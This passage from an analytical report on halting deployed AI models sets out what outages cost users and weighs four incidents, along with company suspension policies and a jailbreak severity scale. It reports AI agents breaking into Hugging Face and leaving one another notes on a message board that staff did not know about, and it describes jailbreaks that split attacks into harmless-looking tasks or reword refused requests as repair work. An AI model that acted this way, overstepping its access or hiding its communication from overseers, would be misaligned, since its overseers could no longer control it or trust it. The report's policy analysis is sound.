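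| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change; newer users up |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Down 6.4%; newest users down 15.2% |

The two later studies differ on whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners. The length of the study period can't fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found their largest weekly fall, about 8%, in the first week, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change in that same week. The two teams also defined beginners differently and chose different comparison countries.

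Total output most plausibly fell by a few per cent, not by half. A fall of that size also fits the wider research on GitHub, where *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found modest gains from AI overall and large differences by experience. But all of these studies count public actions, and a programmer who makes fewer, more careful changes may be doing better work.

Italian programmers had few substitutes at the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that programmers could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues showed that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working. If many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported than in others, but it fell by similar amounts in both.

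### Share prices, analysts and traders

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined Italian companies whose employees did many tasks that ChatGPT could perform or speed up. It compared them with other European companies of similar industry, size and profitability. The exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the others during Italy's ban on ChatGPT and did not noticeably recover in the next two months. Smaller and younger companies lost more. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

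A month without ChatGPT can't explain most of that 9% fall. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit is about 0.6% of its value, so losing all of it would justify only a fall of about that size. Bertomeu and colleagues suggested that investors had become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI, and other bad news for these companies may also have contributed. A developer that included the 9% in c would greatly overestimate the cost of a short halt.

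The version published two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts and has a stronger design. It compares analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same company, so news about the company can't explain any difference between them. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and accuracy fell. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them.

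Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied shorter interruptions in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, which covers eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during the outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where the research began. The fall was larger for companies that had published news just before or during an outage, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). A quick summary would be most useful for those companies.

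*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found a similar effect among individual investors, who made 6.3% fewer trades during outages. A placebo test, which looks for the same pattern where there should be none, found no significant effect.

These results show that many investors were already using ChatGPT in 2023, but fewer trades do not necessarily mean lost money. An investor who trades two hours later may lose nothing, and one investor's missed profit is often another's gain. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3–5% a year more than other hedge funds. If part of that advantage also comes at other investors' expense, an outage costs the funds more than it costs society.

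### What people do without a model

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how people cope without language models, which output statistics don't show. Ten frequent users in South Korea kept a diary while going without them for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, such as sending emails in uncorrected English. One worked overtime. Several also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

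The value of c depends on whether users postpone work or abandon it. If a halt lasts an hour, people can do most of the postponed work later, so counting all the lost output at full value overstates c. Over several days, deadlines pass and more of the loss becomes permanent. The diaries can't show how much, because there were few participants, all of them volunteers who knew when the interruption would end. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

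Asking customers to estimate their own losses is risky too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers were given 246 tasks and allowed to use AI on some of them. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about users' estimates.

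### Why the losses are larger now

Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the International AI Safety Report. Even if each person lost no more from a shutdown than in 2023, the total loss would be much larger.

Each person probably loses more when a service stops now than in 2023. Then, a programmer typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer into a program. Coding agents now carry out whole tasks, which stop when inference stops. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such agents, notes that earlier research mostly covered assistants built into code editors. It is therefore unclear how well the older estimates apply to agents. Other companies' software also calls models automatically,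 often with nobody watching who could switch to another method.

Long use can make the loss worse by weakening the skills people would fall back on. A junior developer in Oh and colleagues' study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A full halt stops the model everywhere, so users could not get around it with a VPN, as they easily could with the Italian ban.

### Rivals, fallback models and notice

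Users lose less than they would have in 2023 because they can now choose from several strong models. One of Oh and colleagues' participants preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking another person for help. A company can prepare by connecting its software to two providers in advance, but it needs to check that they are independent, because two products may run on the same model or infrastructure. In November 2025, for example, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services.

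The developer can also offer a fallback model, usually an older one, and send customers' requests to it automatically. This helps customers who have no second provider, but they need to test it beforehand, because software built around one model may not work properly with another. The developer also has to test whether the bypass that caused the halt works on the older model. If it does, attackers will switch to that model too, and the fallback will reduce the harm the halt prevents as well as the disruption it causes.

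Announcing a halt in advance helps customers but also prompts attackers to hurry. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by publishing its fallback arrangements long before any incident. Customers can then prepare without attackers learning when a halt is coming.

If a developer halted one model today, and users had a good fallback and several rival services, each user could lose less than an Italian user lost when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023. Losing all of the developer's models at once would be much worse.

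### From lost output to the cost of an hour

An estimate of lost output enters the formula in four steps. Let n be the number of people at work in the affected group, v the value of an hour of their work, d the share of output they lose and f the share of that loss that a fallback recovers. Then

c = n · v · d · (1 − f)

Suppose a halt affects a million programmers whose work is worth $40 an hour. Using the 6.4% fall reported by Bonabi and colleagues, the hourly loss c is 1,000,000 × $40 × 0.064, or $2.56 million. A fallback that recovers 80% of the loss reduces c to about $0.5 million. If the halt would prevent $10 million of harm an hour during a real attack, it is better than doing nothing when the probability of a real attack is greater than c divided by $10 million.

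| Output lost | c without a fallback | Threshold | c with a fallback | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.80 million | 8% | $0.16 million | 1.6% |
| 6.4% | $2.56 million | 26% | $0.51 million | 5% |
| 10% | $4.00 million | 40% | $0.80 million | 8% |

*Illustrative figures for programmers only. The first and last rows are roughly the margin of error of the 6.4% estimate.*

In this example, the fallback cuts the threshold to a fifth, as much as moving from the top of the margin of error to the bottom. It also reduces what customers lose, which a more precise estimate can't do. A developer may gain more from building and testing a fallback than from refining the estimate.

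n has to cover the same group as the study. The 6.4% is an average over all active Italian GitHub users in the sample, including those who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them used it and the others were unaffected, the ChatGPT users lost about 26% on average. Multiplying 6.4% by the number of ChatGPT users alone would then make c four times too small.

### Hospitals, utilities and security teams

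Average lost output is a poor measure of what users lose when an interruption could injure someone. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters loses staff time, as an office would. A hospital that uses one to decide which scans doctors read first could miss an emergency, unless staff can immediately go back to their previous way of prioritizing scans. A power company faces the same difference between using a model to write reports and using it to help operators respond to a fault.

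Very small probabilities can account for most of c in these cases. Suppose that 2,000 hospitals rely on a model and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. If an hour's halt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death at each hospital, it adds $20,000 to c. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds $2 million, nearly as much as all the programmers in the example lose without a fallback. A developer has to ask these customers what they use the model for and whether they have practised working without it, because studies of GitHub or stock trading don't show which figure is closer.

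A halt after a security failure may also take the model away from security teams while attackers with their own copy keep using it. An open-weight model on the team's own computers can serve as a fallback, even if it is weaker. For hospitals and utilities, the safest fallback may be ordinary software or a trained person, since neither depends on an AI provider.

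## AI security failures since 2023 and how much was switched off

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to four security failures between 2023 and 2026 with measures ranging from banning a group of accounts to withdrawing two models worldwide. The only full halt was in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a government order.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | For how long | Condition for return |
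|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Users saw strangers' chat titles | OpenAI | ChatGPT | About 4 hours for most users, 10 for all | A patch |
| Claude, September 2025 | Suspicious activity that proved to be espionage | Anthropic | The attackers' accounts | The model never stopped | None needed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report of a bypass | US Commerce Department | Both models, for everyone | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | A stricter classifier and promises to the government |
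| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Some internal runs | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | Stronger isolation and monitoring |

### ChatGPT goes offline for a day

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests and triggered a hidden bug, according to its report *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. ChatGPT kept recently used data in a cache, and many users' requests shared the same connections to it. When the server cancelled a request partway through, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user.

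OpenAI took ChatGPT down that morning after users reported seeing the titles of strangers' chats (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles*, 2023). By then the leak had lasted about nine hours. OpenAI's public log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), appears to use universal time. If so, engineers identified the cause shortly before noon in California and restored service at 2:14 p.m., and every user had ChatGPT back by about 8 p.m. Chat history, where the leak had appeared, came back later. OpenAI logged the outage as a fault in ChatGPT's web interface, so it seems to have closed one product and left its models available to other companies through the API.

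OpenAI stopped the service before it knew how serious the leak was. That day, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that users had not been able to see the substance of other people's conversations. Later that week, OpenAI said that the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible. It had found that the bug might have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of cards, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during those nine hours. OpenAI believed that very few people had seen these details, because a subscriber had to open a particular page or a misdirected email to see them. Even so, if OpenAI had waited to measure the harm before stopping the service, it would have left payment data exposed while it investigated.

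OpenAI did not need outside approval to restore the service. It tested its patch, added a check that stored data belonged to the person requesting it, and searched its logs for other mismatches. These steps were probably enough, because the bug had a known cause and no attacker was looking for another way in.

### Anthropic bans spies and keeps Claude running

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. It got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks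 and posing as a security firm. Claude did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The model stayed available to everyone else. Anthropic also improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect them earlier.

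The attack was real, so the case for a halt depended on how much harm the bans let through. Banning the attackers costs other customers almost nothing. In the earlier formula for choosing between a halt and a partial measure, p is therefore 1 and b, the measure's cost relative to a halt, is close to 0. A halt is better only if

h·(1 − a) > c

Halting the model everywhere would have been justified only if the attackers' remaining accounts did more harm each hour than cutting off every customer. That seems unlikely for break-ins at a few organisations, but Anthropic did not publish enough to check. Its full report omits how many accounts the group had, how long each lasted, and whether any break-in succeeded after the first detection. The bypass did not depend on a particular account, so the group could have tried it again from new ones.

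Anthropic argued that it should keep offering such models because defenders need the same abilities, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. A halt would have deprived security teams at other companies of a useful tool, but Anthropic's investigators could have kept using it.

### Claude Fable 5 from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

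Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

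Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic kept them running, and the Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline.

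Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, but it didn't order a worldwide halt. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

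A block by country, like the one OpenAI used in Italy, would not have satisfied the order, because an internet connection shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. A mistake could also have brought criminal penalties, according to the copy of the order that Herrera and Nolan describe.

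Business customers make such checks even harder, because the developer may know which company is paying for a request but not which employee sent it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for software that still called the withdrawn models, including software that automatically switches to the newest model.

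Mythos 5 was easier to restore in part because Anthropic already knew which organisations used it. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed access for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had no comparable list for the general public, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

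A developer can therefore make a halt only as narrow as its existing access controls allow. To keep hospitals or security teams connected during an emergency, it has to identify them and set up separate access beforehand. It can't prepare for every possible restriction, though. A list of verified hospitals would not have helped Anthropic sort hospital staff by nationality, and collecting every user's citizenship in advance would burden users and create more private data to protect.

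Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. As written, the order barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from using Fable 5 but would have let an American criminal keep using it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that restricting access by nationality might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thought it plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expressed more doubt, because users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

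### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently provide. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what the criteria for restoring access were and who would decide.

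The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

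Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether the fix justifies the continuing disruption to programmers.

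The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can look for others. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testing both gives better evidence than testing the repair alone, though this account comes from Anthropic. The finding also makes the halt harder to justify, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

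### What the bypass gave an attacker

The Amazon researchers had reworded a request that Fable 5 refused, so that it resembled ordinary repair work. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers no added capability. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. All eight other models it named could also reproduce the exploit.

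Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, argued that defenders need models to find and repair flaws, and that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully block the technique without weakening the model for them (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). She was partly right, because the new classifier does block the technique but also blocks more legitimate work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome and had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, but the letter's signatories included people at competing companies such as Google.

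David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the opposite account. He said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong answer to concerns about what Amazon's technique produced. But officials could also have feared that an easy bypass meant the safeguards as a whole were weak, and that someone might soon reach the underlying model's full hacking abilities, which GPT-5.5 did not have. The comparison can't rule that out because it covers only the outputs of one narrow bypass.

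If good safeguards often fail in this way, officials had less reason to worry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) described a test of Anthropic's defences in which more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced some narrow bypasses but no universal one. A narrow bypass is therefore weak evidence of a wider failure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak Amazon's report is as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously flawed. Suppose the chance of serious flaws was 10% before the report. If testers quickly find a narrow bypass in 95% of badly protected models and 80% of well-protected ones, the report raises that chance only to about 12%. A bypass as simple as Amazon's might be rarer in well-protected models. If testers find one in only 30% of them, the chance rises to 26%.

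Anthropic's design supports the lower estimate. The company had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, as a margin around the dangerous ones. It said Amazon's technique had got through only this margin. No tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

### Security reasons and political ones

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred its models from military work, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, saying it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to cut ties with the company.

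Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the controls a punishment and the arrangement that followed "a licensing system in disguise". An anonymous source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

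Some security concerns were unrelated to Amazon's report. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless.

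Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. That suggests a wider policy on powerful models, although the government sent OpenAI a request before a full launch and Anthropic an order after one. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by repeatedly describing its product as too dangerous to release.

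Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the bureau had not put the order through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot check it. That makes the officials' motives matter more, although officials who act for political reasons can still be right about a danger.

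### Was the Fable 5 halt a false alarm?

Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had done something its safeguards were meant to prevent, so this was not a false alarm, if a false alarm means that nothing had gone wrong.

The decision rule depends on how much harm a halt prevents. If attackers could get the same help from eight other models, stopping Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm from Amazon's technique, so h was smaller than c however likely anyone was to use it. On the public evidence, the halt was therefore a false alarm under this rule.

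It is fairer to judge officials by what they could have known on 12 June. They had a new report about a model whose own maker had warned of its abilities, but they had not yet tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same. A short pause to run that comparison might have been reasonable. Anthropic had done its own by that evening, so government testers could perhaps have repeated it within a day. If so, 18 of the 19 days need another justification.

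Anthropic could also have taken a partial measure by tightening its classifiers and sending every request that resembled security work to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. This would have inconvenienced programmers but spared people who used Fable 5 for anything else. Officials eventually accepted a classifier as the repair, so they can't have thought the approach useless, though those who distrusted the existing classifiers might have objected that attackers could disguise their requests.

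The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the government must find in writing that there is broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a model. The Fable 5 shutdown would probably have failed this test, since nobody has publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's technique.

The government may hold classified evidence of a greater danger, but then it is odd that one classifier and a set of promises were enough to end the halt. The promises make more sense if officials mainly wanted a say in who could use Mythos and how Anthropic would release its next models. A halt for that purpose could have served a security goal, but the bypass would then have been only an opportunity to impose it.

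Anthropic's refusal to pause may also have been a mistake. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or suspend access. If a voluntary one-day pause would have satisfied officials, it would have meant less expected downtime than refusing, provided the chance of a 19-day order was greater than 1 in 19, or about 5%. But nobody knows whether one day would have been enough, and a developer that stops its model whenever an official asks may encourage more such requests.

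### OpenAI stops some of its own agents

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI restricted its internal use of models and kept the public service running.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then examined each workload (a training run, test or experiment) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, and others needed further changes. The company gave safety research priority in the move to better-protected systems.

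OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

OpenAI had another reason for the training pause besides the break-in. It had found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, so it might have paused some training even without the break-in.

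OpenAI could be more selective than Anthropic had been in June because it controlled and could inspect every workload. It needed to know what each run could do and which systems the run could reach, but it didn't have to identify millions of strangers.

Delaying research mostly hurts the developer, at least at first, whereas the break-in hurt other companies. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delay to research. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

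Each workload could return once it had closer monitoring and stronger isolation from the internet and other internal systems. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. Before the break-in, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to Forlini, the agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that staff did not know about. The less a developer knows about what its workloads were doing, the less reliably it can decide which ones may resume.

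### How far four cases go

The cases show that a company can stop a served model quickly. Anthropic took two models offline less than five hours after a written order. The cases also suggest that how long a restart takes depends heavily on who has to be convinced. OpenAI restored ChatGPT the same day on its own judgement, while Anthropic needed the government's agreement and took 19 days to restore Fable 5. But the government's involvement can't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's problem was a software bug with a known cause, which is easier to resolve than Anthropic's dispute about safeguards.

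None of the cases shows how much harm a full halt prevents during a serious attack, because no halt followed the confirmed attack in September 2025 and no attack is publicly known in the case of the June 2026 halt. No one has measured what users lost in either 2026 case. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but that warning does not estimate customers' losses.

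These four cases can't provide a rate either, because they are a selective sample, like the famous product suspensions. By August 2026 every major AI developer had recently reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Much of the detail about the four cases also comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous officials.

The Fable 5 halt could make future evidence harder to get. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing findings with government testers if disclosure can lead to enforcement. Neither is evidence that anyone has withheld a report, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if someone had.

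## Rules already written for suspending a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. These set conditions for releasing a model, but none specifies a security failure that would oblige the company to withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI has a stricter rule for its own research, under which staff pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly dismiss the alarm. Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would let officials order a halt, and the European Commission can already seek the withdrawal of a model from the European market. The most detailed of the American bills sets deadlines for appealing against a halt but no criteria for ending one.

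### What companies promise about models already in use

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Much of the detail in such policies concerns the safeguards a model needs before release. If someone finds a way around the safeguards after release, the company faces a different problem, because it has already judged them good enough.

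Anthropic once had a rule that was close to a trigger for suspending a model after a security failure. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it promised to restrict deployment if it could not show that a model had the safeguards its abilities required. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model in one subject. The company also had to show that it would find and fix bypasses promptly before it could count its safeguards as adequate.

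Anthropic gave up that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This argument is stronger against pausing research than against halting a deployed model for a few days. A short halt may lose a company some customers, but its research can continue.

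Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, contains two promises to delay development and deployment, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

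Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for continuing depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models already are, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve it too.

These reviews are too infrequent to guide a decision during an attack. Anthropic also promises extra analyses between reports when it has a new and more dangerous model, but not when a safeguard fails. The policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, the danger at issue when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

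OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, deals with incidents more directly. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it and look for the cause.

The framework does not specify how severe an incident must be to justify a halt, who could order one, or what OpenAI would have to show before restoring service. The internal plan may be more specific, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its plans included escalation thresholds. OpenAI has not published those thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether it follows them.

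OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that OpenAI applies alongside the newer one, commits the company to withholding models until it has reduced their risks enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The thresholds describe abilities, and people can disagree about whether a model has reached one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two critics told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the model responsible seemed to have reached the Critical level for hacking, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards before development can continue. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this.

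By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

An internal pause at OpenAI could serve as an example for reinstatement criteria. In July 2026 the company reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in ways its tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The new tests were an important step because the old ones had missed the problem.

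Google DeepMind's commitments about deployed models are looser. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may update its safeguards and its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, after monitoring or an incident. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, reviews important changes. The company also considers uplift, the added ability a model gives its users, in light of what other public models can do. If a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to inform governments.

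In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its response to a dangerous model might include pausing deployment until it had adequate safeguards. The matching passage in the 2026 version discusses applying safeguards but does not mention a pause. The change may matter little in practice, since the earlier wording said only that a pause was possible. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, called the new governance section thin and found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

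### Grading a bypass from 0 to 4

A company could make a more specific promise if it had an agreed way to grade the severity of bypasses. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, meant to let developers and governments describe a bypass in the same terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it, according to Quartz (2026). The grades are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each grade to be several times as serious as the one below it.

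A bypass receives a score on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes much effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
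| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores determines the initial grade. This could give a high grade to a bypass that is famous and easy to use but barely helps anyone. Anthropic avoids the worst cases by assigning CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. Adding the scores also makes sense because each grade stands for a multiple of the one below, so adding is like multiplying the quantities behind the scores. Harm similarly grows with both the damage per attack and the number of attackers.

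The calculated grade is a floor, which people may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- the bypass has revealed something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
- no repair is likely soon
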